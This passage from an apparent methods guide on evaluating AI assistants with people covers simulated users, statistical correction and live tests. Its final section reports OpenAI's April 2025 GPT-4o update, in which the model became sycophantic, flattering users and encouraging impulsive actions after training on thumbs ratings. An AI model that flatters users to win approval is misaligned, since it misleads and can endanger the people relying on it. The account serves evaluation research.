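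Chang and colleagues made a similar saving. Their first pilot, with 100 people, included a third model, GPT-4o mini. Its users' accuracy did not differ significantly from that of GPT-4o users, so the researchers dropped it and collected more answers for each remaining model. The pilot was too small to show that the two models were equally good, but dropping one was a reasonable way to use a limited budget.

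### New models need new participants

When a company releases a new model, a tester can run existing benchmark questions on it the same afternoon. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that repeating a study with people requires recruiting a new group. The original participants have already seen the tasks, may remember the answers, and have had months more practice with AI. Adding one more model with 325 users would cost up to about $2,050 at ChatBench's rates, while another trial the size of METR's would cost $74,000 at METR's rates.

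The charity can't replace its advisers, so it would have to write new cases. It would also need to repeat the handbook condition as a control. If advisers got 65% right with the old assistant in spring and 72% with a new one in autumn, the gain might come from the new model, easier cases or better advisers. Comparing the handbook scores from spring and autumn would show how much the cases and the advisers account for.

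### How long a result lasts

How quickly a result goes out of date varies. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. By the time the paper came out the following February, people had largely stopped using the models its estimate described. METR's finding that AI slowed developers down also became a poor guide to current tools within a year, by which time METR believed that AI was probably speeding them up.

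Some parts of a result stay useful longer than others. An accuracy figure for one model may be useless once the provider withdraws that model. The difference from a control group holds only while the control group's habits stay the same. Explanations of why people behave as they do, for example why they leave out facts when they type a question, can stay useful longer.

Changes in the control group can also hide progress. If each year's control group uses better everyday AI than the last, every study might find a modest benefit while people's absolute performance rises steeply. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Studies can make the rise visible by reporting each group's success rate as well as the difference between the groups.

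Some results overstated the effect from the start. The guidelines cite large replication projects in the social and behavioural sciences, where repeated studies typically found effects less than half the original size. Small studies contribute to this problem. In the charity's 12-case study, only a difference of more than 11 points would be statistically significant. If an assistant's true benefit were 5 points, any significant result in its favour would show more than twice that benefit.

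The charity should therefore decide in advance what would make it test again. Good reasons include a new model version, changes to the assistant's instructions or search, a new housing law, and a large turnover of advisers. For a new version, it could start by rerunning the old enquiries and the conversations in which facts arrive late. If the new version does worse, the charity has reason to stop the update. If it does as well, a few advisers can try it in a session to look for new problems, and a full study can wait until the charity is choosing between assistants again.

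### What a report must record

Readers can't judge whether a result still applies if they don't know what the researchers did. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that AI companies' reports often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a planning exercise.

Existing reporting checklists cover parts of the problem. CONSORT-AI covers clinical trials of AI, and STREAM covers benchmark tests for chemical and biological risks but excludes trials with people. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarise medical evidence, follows two other checklists, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART. Its appendix lists where the paper covers each TRIPOD-LLM item and why any item doesn't apply, which makes omissions easy to spot.

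For a study of people using AI, a reader needs at least the following:

- the exact model version and settings, the hidden instructions, the documents it could search, the dates of use and any change during the study
- how the researchers recruited and paid people, and how experienced those people were with the work and with AI
- the full tasks, the time limits and the reasons for choosing those tasks
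- what the control group could use, how the researchers assigned people to conditions, and how much each group actually used AI
- the main outcome and the planned analysis, with the date when the researchers fixed them and every later change
- the marking form, what the markers knew and how well they agreed
- the planned sample size and the assumptions behind it
- how many people started, finished and entered the analysis in each condition, with a reason for every exclusion
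- each group's result and the difference between them, with an interval that allows for repeated answers from the same person and for the choice of questions
- harmful errors in every condition, including the control
- who funded the study, and whether an AI company provided money or free access
- where others can find the data, conversation logs and analysis code, or who may inspect them if they are confidential

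Access to the data matters even when the report is complete. In a large project cited by the guidelines, other researchers reanalysed published data using methods they considered reasonable. They reached the same broad conclusion as the original study 74% of the time, but only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original estimate.

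## Using simulated users in place of people

Evaluating with people requires another round of recruiting for each new model. A language model simulating a user can hold a thousand conversations with a new model in an afternoon. If simulated advisers made the same mistakes as the charity's real ones, the charity could test each new assistant without taking advisers away from their calls.

### How a simulated user works

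*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of AI customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. Before each conversation, the simulated customer receives instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money. She is also in debt, sad and not very talkative.

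Each time the agent replies, the simulator is given its instructions and the conversation so far, and writes the next message. It can't see the agent looking up or changing orders, so it can't check the agent's claim that an exchange went through. The conversation ends when the simulator sends a fixed stop message. A program then checks whether the shop's database is in the one correct final state and whether the agent's replies contained the required facts.

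Simulators also need rules about when to reveal information. The guidelines in *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tell the simulator to give out information gradually, wait for the agent to ask for specific details, and treat anything missing from the scenario as unknown. Stopping rules vary. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit in which the session runs until the simulator ends it or reaches a maximum number of turns.

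The charity could write instructions like these for a simulated adviser:

| Part | Instruction for one case |
|---|---|
| Role | Housing adviser, two years' experience, typing while a tenant talks |
| Goal | Find out whether the tenant must leave by the end of the month |
| Known at the start | The landlord has sent a written notice |
| Revealed only if asked | The tenancy began in March; the landlord never protected the deposit |
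| Attitude | Believes a legal rule if the assistant names its source |
| Stop | When ready to advise the tenant, or after ten messages |

Every row is an assumption about advisers. The fourth determines how much an assistant gains by asking good questions. The fifth largely determines how many wrong answers reach the tenant, which is one of the main things the charity wants to find out.

Recordings of real sessions can replace some of these assumptions. Resending the old messages word for word doesn't work well. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that a reply such as "yes" makes no sense if the new system has asked a different question. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a simulated user instead adapts a recorded coding session to a new agent. The ranking of models changed with how users steered them, for example by giving details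 at the start or only when a certain situation arose.

### Simulated and real customers compared

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated customers give the same results as real people. They first ran all 115 shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent, changing only the model that played the customer.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
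|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The same agent's score varied by up to 9 points depending on which simulated customer it was tested with. A supplier could raise its agent's score as much by choosing a helpful simulator as by improving the agent. Seshadri and colleagues note that newer models' training data may have included the tasks, which could explain part of the difference.

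The researchers then chose 18 tasks for people to try, three from each of six difficulty levels. They had set a task's level by how many times GPT-4o succeeded, from zero to five, in five earlier runs where it played both agent and customer. Roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent. The researchers removed names and personality cues from the instructions so that people and simulators had the same goals and nobody had to act a character.

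To compare the two, the researchers adapted a measure called expected calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of human sessions at that level. The error is zero if the two rates match at every level.

The agent succeeded in 50% of sessions with simulated users and 45.2% with American participants. These averages were fairly close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. If we weight these two groups of tasks equally, their average error is (30.8 + 21.0) / 2 = 25.9 points.

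Part of this error probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. They used the same five simulated runs both to set the difficulty levels and to compare with people. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs by chance about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Fresh simulated runs would probably have come somewhat closer to the human results.

The results also differed between groups of people. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

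| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
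| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent served speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) worse, by 8 points in the youngest group and 19 in the oldest. Across all ages, the gap remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people, and the study can't separate dialect from other differences between its Black and White participants. The differences between countries could be due to chance. A standard simulator gives a single figure for everybody, so an evaluator who relied on it would not learn that the agent failed some customers more often.

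Simulated users can also mislead an evaluator about what to fix. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and decided who was responsible for each failure. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone for 49% of failures and the user alone for 40%. With people, they blamed the agent for about 24% and the user for 62%. If the charity studied only failures with simulated users, it might spend its time correcting the assistant's errors when its advisers mostly needed help describing a case.

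Changing the simulator's instructions didn't reliably solve the problem. The simulated customers used polite phrases in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people, so the researchers told them to be less polite. That reduced the calibration error for AAVE speakers and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but increased it for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Giving the simulator an Indian name and city brought its results 7.9 points closer to those of Indian participants, but the Kenyan version's results moved 8.6 points further from those of Kenyan participants.

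The study covers one agent from 2024 and one kind of shop. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found similar weaknesses in a broader set of simulators. They had 451 people carry out the 165 shop and airline tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators gave too much information at once, rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, and made the agent look more successful than it was with people. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

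In medicine, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* replaced participants with simulated patients who consulted the same chatbots. The simulated patients did better on average than the real participants and varied less. In 26 of the 30 sets of ten runs, their decisions about what kind of care to seek were either all right or all wrong, so ten runs of the same simulated conversation can reveal much less than watching ten people. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real participants scored only about 2 to 3 points higher, and even that relationship was uncertain.

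### Ten deliberate faults

Researchers have published several ways to check a simulator before using it. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these checks work. Every author is affiliated with Arena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena voting site, and two are also at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Arena's rankings depend on real users, so the company has an interest in how well alternatives to them perform.

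The researchers started with real sessions in which people used AI agents to make things like apps, games and documents. A model read each session and wrote a profile of the user, with their goal, requirements, writing style and conditions for stopping. A simulated user with that profile then went through the task again with another agent. They repeated these replays with one of ten faults added to the simulator. A check that works should give the faulty replays a lower score.

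| Fault | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Favouritism | The user excuses one agent's errors and praises it more |
| Lasting dissatisfaction | The user stays critical even when the new agent does well |
| Approving broken work | The user accepts results with errors or missing parts |
| Stopping early | The session ends after about half the original number of messages |
| Telling all at once | The user states every requirement in the first two messages |
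| Wrong goal | The user steers towards a different product |
| Forgotten requirements | The profile no longer lists what the user insisted on |
| Changed personality | The user writes in a contrasting style |
| Debugging for the agent | The user diagnoses faults and proposes fixes |
| Changed language | The user switches language after the first message |

Among the existing checks, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six of the ten faults, VISTA caught five, and the index by Zhou, Sun and colleagues caught none. All four missed favouritism, the most worrying fault for someone choosing between two products. Some checks even scored faulty users higher than normal ones. For example, VISTA's best measure nearly always gave a higher score to a group of simulated users who all approved broken work than to the normal group. A user who accepts everything can still stay on topic and follow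 their profile, so a check for consistency is unlikely to flag them.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a check with three levels:

- **Ranking of agents.** For each agent, a judging model counts how often simulated users accept the work or end the session, and subtracts how often they correct or reject it. The check compares the resulting ranking with one based on real users.
- **Behaviour of the whole group.** The check compares simulated and real users on the kinds of request they make, the length of their messages and sessions, their reactions to errors, and how much of the information comes from them.
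- **Faithfulness in each session.** The check asks whether the simulated user kept the goal, requirements and personality of the person it represents.

This new check caught all ten faults, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same team chose the faults and designed the check, and a fault counted as caught if any one of the check's measures fell reliably. The difference between catching a fault and missing it could also be small. Favouritism, for example, lowered the new check's ranking agreement by 0.04, which counted as caught, and lowered SimulatorArena's by 0.03, which didn't.

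The new check's group-level measures also missed sessions that stopped early, because the normal simulator wrote more messages than real people did and cutting its sessions short made them look more realistic. The check is better suited to choosing a simulator than to filtering out individual faulty sessions. When the researchers set its best measure strictly enough to reject 95% of the replays with faults in the user's goal, requirements or personality, it also rejected 90% of the normal ones.

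The researchers then applied the check to six simulators, using 351 real sessions. They had built three of the six themselves, using Claude Sonnet 5 and two OpenAI models, Terra and Luna. Each level has a score out of 100.

| Simulator | Ranking | Group behaviour | Each session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Researchers' own, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
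| Researchers' own, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench (a successor to τ-bench) | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator was best at all three levels. SimulatorArena's ranking of the agents was closest to that of real users, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67. For nine agents with no ties, that means it put six of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. The Sonnet 5 simulator was more faithful but got about ten pairs wrong. For a buyer who only needs to know which product is better, the simulator that sounds most like real users may not be the best choice.

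Two of the conversations show how this can happen. In one, a person had asked for a logo and a banner for a video channel. In the replays, one agent made the image files and another only wrote instructions for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". In the other, the real user, a gamer with no coding background, reported that the app wasn't updating, while his simulated counterpart told the agent which line of code to correct. Similarly, a simulated housing adviser could mention the tenancy's start date unprompted, because the model playing the adviser can draw on enough housing law to recognise that the date matters.

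### Training a simulator on real conversations

General-purpose models are trained to give good answers, which doesn't prepare them well to simulate a user who leaves out much of the question. Chang and colleagues tried to correct this by training a simulator on the conversations they collected for ChatBench.

Chang and colleagues built their simulator on GPT-4o. Given a benchmark question, it writes an opening message to the chatbot. After each reply, it either writes another message or, if the conversation has answered the question, gives its final choice. They fine-tuned the simulator (trained it further) on the real conversations about 237 of the questions, then tested it on the other 159 by generating ten conversations per question from scratch.

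The table shows how well each method predicted people's accuracy on those unseen questions. The average error is in percentage points per question.

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Average error | Correlation, Llama | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

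Training the simulator raised its correlation by 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for Llama. Before training, it made too few human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do. Its correlations were also lower than those of the free-text test, which needs no simulated conversation. An evaluator who adds an untrained simulator to a benchmark may therefore spend more and get a less accurate prediction.

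After training, the simulator beat the free-text test clearly for GPT-4o but only narrowly for Llama. An average error of 15 to 17 points per question is still too large to predict how people will do on a particular case, though some of that error comes from the small number of people who answered each question.

Chang and colleagues tested the simulator on new questions, but the subjects, the two chatbots and the type of participant were the same as in its training. They didn't test whether it would work for a third chatbot, which is what an evaluator would most want from it. Training for realism in general seems to help less. Among the simulators that Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested, four models trained to imitate users or behave like people scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on their index, well below the best general-purpose model. MIMESIS-9B, another trained simulator, had the lowest scores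 for ranking and for individual sessions in the Arena study. The ChatBench result suggests that training works when the examples come from the same task, but that dataset has 7,336 conversations and the charity will have a few hundred.

### Correcting simulated results with human sessions

The charity can still use a biased simulator if it measures the bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that combines many predictions with a few real measurements to produce confidence intervals that are valid however bad the predictions are.

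Suppose a supplier releases a new model, C, and the charity by then has 1,100 cases with approved answers. Simulated advisers work through all of them with C, and real advisers do the same for 100 that the charity picks at random.

| Cases | Simulated success | Human success |
|---|---|---|
| The other 1,000 | 70% | not measured |
| The random 100 | 70% | 53% |

If the charity treated the 1,000 simulated sessions as though they were human, it would report a success rate of 70% with a 95% interval of 67 to 73%. The figure would be precise and wrong. Prediction-powered inference adds the difference that the charity observed on the 100 shared cases:

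corrected rate = simulated rate on the 1,000 + (human rate on the 100 − simulated rate on the 100)

= 70 + (53 − 70) = 53%

In this example the corrected rate is the same as the human result alone, because the simulator scored 70% on both sets. If it had scored only 66% on the 100 shared cases, that would suggest those cases were harder than usual, and the corrected rate would be 70 + (53 − 66) = 57%. The simulated sessions therefore help show whether the human sample was typical.

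How much they contribute depends on the standard error:

standard error = √(v_d / 100 + v_s / 1,000)

Here v_d is the variance of the difference between the human and simulated results on the same case, and v_s is the variance of the simulated results. Suppose that on 25 of the shared cases the simulated adviser succeeded and the real one failed, and that on 8 the reverse happened. The difference is 17 points, as it should be. Then v_d = 0.33 − 0.17² ≈ 0.301 and v_s = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so:

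standard error = √(0.301 / 100 + 0.21 / 1,000) ≈ 0.057

That is 5.7 points. The human sessions alone have a standard error of √(0.53 × 0.47 / 100) ≈ 0.050, or 5.0 points, so adding 1,000 simulated sessions made the estimate less precise.

Now suppose the disagreements were 19 and 2. The simulator still overestimates the success rate by 17 points, but its results differ from people's on 21 cases instead of 33. The variance v_d falls to about 0.181 and the standard error to 4.5 points, which is lower than with the human sessions alone. The method can remove a steady bias of any size, but not the noise that comes from the simulator succeeding where people fail and failing where they succeed.

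Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, guard against this loss by giving the simulated results a weight, λ:

corrected rate = human rate on the 100 + λ × (simulated rate on the 1,000 − simulated rate on the 100)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulator. The best weight depends on how closely the human results (Y) and the simulated results (f) vary together:

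λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + 100/1,000) × Var(f)]

| Disagreements | Human sessions alone | Original method | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 8 | 5.0 points | 5.7 points | 4.7 points (λ ≈ 0.34) |
| 19 and 2 | 5.0 points | 4.5 points | 4.1 points (λ ≈ 0.60) |

The weighted method does better in both cases, but the gains are modest, worth about 12 extra human sessions in the first case and 51 in the second. Running more simulations wouldn't help much, because the share of human sessions the charity can save is at most the square of the correlation between the human and simulated results. The correlations here are about 0.35 and 0.61, so it could save at most about 12% of sessions in the first case and 37% in the second.

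The method requires the 100 cases to be a random sample of the same kind of case as the 1,000, so the charity can't give its advisers only the easy ones. The charity must also use the same simulator, settings and marking for all the simulated sessions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the predictions must not depend on the data being analysed, so the charity can't train or adjust its simulator on those 100 human sessions. The standard errors also assume that the sessions are independent, which makes them slightly too small when thirty advisers handle 100 cases.

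Within those limits, the charity can save the solicitor's time by having a model mark all the simulated sessions, so that the solicitor marks only the 100 human ones. This works because the comparison on the shared cases corrects for a lenient marker as well as for an unrealistic simulated user. To plan the number of human sessions, the charity can use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which give the ordinary sample size when the simulator is uninformative. Counting simulated sessions as human ones would make the planned sample too small.

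### Validate, screen, confirm

The charity's study will produce human sessions on twelve cases, with ten advisers using each assistant on each case. Before C arrives, the charity can use these sessions to decide how far to trust a simulator.

1. **Validate the simulator on human sessions.** Run simulated advisers on the same cases with A and B. Compare success case by case, how often advisers leave out facts, how often they accept wrong answers, and which assistant comes out ahead. Look at new and experienced advisers separately if there are enough of them. Twelve cases are too few for a precise comparison, but they can expose a simulator that never makes a mistake. Then add a deliberate fault, such as accepting every reply, and see whether the comparison reveals it. Drop the simulator if the free-text test predicts the human results just as well.
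2. **Screen new models with simulation.** Run C on many cases with at least two different models playing the adviser. Reject C if it does far worse than the present assistant with both of them, or if it gives dangerous advice in reply to messages that a real adviser might plausibly send. A good result earns C a test with people and nothing more, since simulated users tend to make systems look better than they are.
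3. **Confirm with people before buying.** Have advisers work through a random sample of the simulated cases with C and with the present assistant, and combine the results using the weighted method. Base the decision on the corrected difference between the two. Keep these sessions to validate the next version of the simulator, and collect new ones to test the next model.

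## Evaluating with users of a live product

Once the charity installs an assistant, advisers will use it on real, unscripted calls. Companies that run AI products learn from this kind of use in three ways. They randomly give some users a different version and compare the groups, record users' ratings and behaviour, and look at public websites where visitors compare two unnamed models. All three methods use people's own tasks, but those tasks have no answer key, so evaluators mostly learn what users did and what they liked.

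### Randomised tests and logs

In a randomised live test, often called an A/B test, a company randomly assigns each user to the current version or a new one, and users carry on with their work. The test includes users' stored history, which made replies differ between accounts in the study by Wang, Ho and Koyejo. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes running such tests on a small number of ChatGPT users before an update. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side replies, and patterns of use.

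The main advantage of a live product is its large number of users. Suppose 2% of users give the old version a thumbs-down and 2.2% give the new one the same rating. Detecting that difference takes about 81,000 users per version, according to the formula the charity used to plan its study. A popular chatbot can reach that many users quickly. Even if the charity counted every call as a separate user, thirty advisers taking 20 calls a week each would need more than five years to take enough calls.

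Logs without random assignment are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If complaints rise after an update, the cause could be the update, a new group of users or harder questions. Ratings also have a selection effect, because most people never leave one. If 800 of 1,000 conversations go well, and 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the annoyed ones leave a rating, the company receives 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down for a product that usually works. Ratings can also make a product look better than it is, which is more dangerous for the charity, because an adviser who believes a wrong deadline may well give it a thumbs-up.

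### How votes become a rating

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, is the best-known voting site. A visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one reply, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Other researchers have used the same method in settings closer to real work. According to *DSArena* (2026), Copilot Arena collects votes inside programmers' coding software, while DSArena itself has people compare complete data-science reports.

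A simple win rate would be unfair, because a model could score well by meeting weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Li and colleagues also used for voice assistants. On the site's scale, which comes from the Elo ratings used in chess, each model has a rating R, and the chance that A beats B is:

Pr(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

| Rating lead | Chance of winning a vote |
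|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

*AutoEval Done Right* (2024) explains that fitting the ratings to the votes is a form of logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Only the differences between ratings affect that chance, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change it.

The formula also predicts results between models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for this to work: the votes must be a fair sample, chains of comparisons must link all the models, and preferences must be consistent, so that a model that beats B also beats whatever B beats. The last condition can fail if programmers judged A against B and poets judged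 B against C.

A model can rank far above another even though users prefer its replies only slightly more often. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on the site in May 2026. The paper gives the first model a 53% chance of beating the fiftieth, but the rating formula gives 57%. With either figure, visitors would prefer the fiftieth model's reply more than 40% of the time.

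### What the vote leaves out

A vote records which reply someone preferred, but not by how much, why, or whether the reply was true. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) cites research suggesting that preference votes reward replies that seem helpful and do little to enforce accuracy, honesty or safety. Writing style also affects votes. In *VisionArena* (2024), which applied the method to models that interpret images, style largely explained the top-rated open model's position.

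An overall rating also combines votes from people who want different things. Moondra and colleagues analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Grok-4 was among the top five overall but came last in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some language groups were small, so chance may explain part of that drop. But the models' ratings were much more spread out when fitted to separate languages than when fitted to random groups of votes, which suggests that language matters.

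Their other main argument is weaker. They point out that around 70% of decisive votes cancel out, with each vote for A over B offset by one for B over A. This would happen even with a clear favourite. If A wins 65 of 100 votes, B's 35 votes cancel 35 of A's, so 70 of the 100 cancel.

Votes for the better of two replies can't show whether either was good enough. Arena's "both are bad" button records that, but people's standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total over that period, and their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

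The increase also appeared when the researchers followed the same voters over time, so new and fussier visitors don't fully explain it. The researchers identified voters by network address, which several people can share. They also had only labels describing the prompts, not the prompts, so harder questions could account for some of the rise. Still, a company that watched only its satisfaction scores could conclude that an unchanged product was getting worse.

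### A dispute over the leaderboard

Companies advertise their positions on Arena, so they have a reason to raise them by any means available. Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site. They found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

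Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because the highest score is partly due to luck. To demonstrate this, researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It pointed out that the uncertainty intervals of the two copies overlapped. It rejected the researchers' simulation, in which testing 10 versions added about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen how much the versions differed. It estimated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect disappears as new votes arrive.

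Both sides are partly right about the two copies, because the gap is no larger than chance would produce, but a company can exploit chance by keeping the higher score. The copies' intervals extended about 20 points on each side, which implies a standard error of about 10. At that level of noise, the best of 10 identical entries would score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20. A model with a 20-point lead wins only 53% of votes, so luck can move a model past close rivals but can't turn a poor model into a leader. Larger gains require versions that actually win more votes, though a model can win votes through its style.

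Some of the remaining disagreement is about which models count as open. Arena objected to Singh and colleagues' figure of about 9% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The 9% covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues reported a separate 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's number.

The researchers also found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena answered that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model as judge, so the result doesn't measure how much a model would gain with real voters. Still, the result shows that access to the site's prompts can help a company, and the researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of them.

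If a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena promised to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. If a supplier quotes its rating to the charity, the charity should ask whether the model on sale is the one people voted on. It should also treat a lead of about 20 points as a tie.

### Asking a representative sample

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) tried to fix several weaknesses of voting sites with a framework called HUMAINE. They work for Prolific, which recruited the participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruitment matters. They paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. The sample covered 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

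Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages, each of which went to both models at once. The participant then answered five questions, with ties allowed: which model did the task better, which communicated better, which conversation went more smoothly, which model they trusted more, and which was better overall.

To allow for ties, the researchers extended the Bradley–Terry model. If η is A's advantage over B for a particular participant and ν measures how readily people declare a tie on that question, then:

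Pr(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Pr(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

The advantage η combines the models' general strengths with adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers weighted these adjustments by each group's share of the census population so that oversampled groups didn't count for too much.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Below the top few, many models were too close to separate. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Chance also affects ranks, but the groups were similar in size, so it doesn't easily explain why the differences were about twice as large for age. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18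 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over, while in Britain it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

The models' ranking also varied by question. Grok 3 came second for doing the task but eighth for communication. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. The models may have been equally safe, but Petrova and colleagues also suggest that ordinary conversations rarely test safety. For example, a conversation about football wouldn't show how a model responds to a suicidal user.

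HUMAINE is still closer to a comparison of replies than to a test of people doing a task. Sending the same message to both models keeps the comparison fair, but it causes a problem with follow-up questions. If one model replies with a question about when a tenancy began and the other guesses the date, the participant's answer goes to both models, so the second benefits from the first one's question.

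### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of a failed update shows how several kinds of evaluation can give good results while a product gets worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before the release, OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

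- **Offline tests** generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- **The live randomised test** suggested that the small number of users who tried the new version liked it.
- **Expert testers**, who spend time talking to each new model, were less happy. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, though nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

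The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had good numbers. It gave the most weight to the users' reaction and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI spent the next two days watching early use and feedback. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

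OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together had made the model more sycophantic. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable replies. The live test was a poor independent check because it also used thumbs ratings, so it partly measured whether the model had learned to get what training had rewarded.

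A larger live test wouldn't have solved this, because more ratings make the estimate of approval more precise but can't reveal a harm that users approve of. Suppose a man asks whether to stop taking his medication, the model praises his courage, and he gives it a thumbs-up. That rating counts in the new version's favour. Ratings given straight after a reply also miss what happens later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

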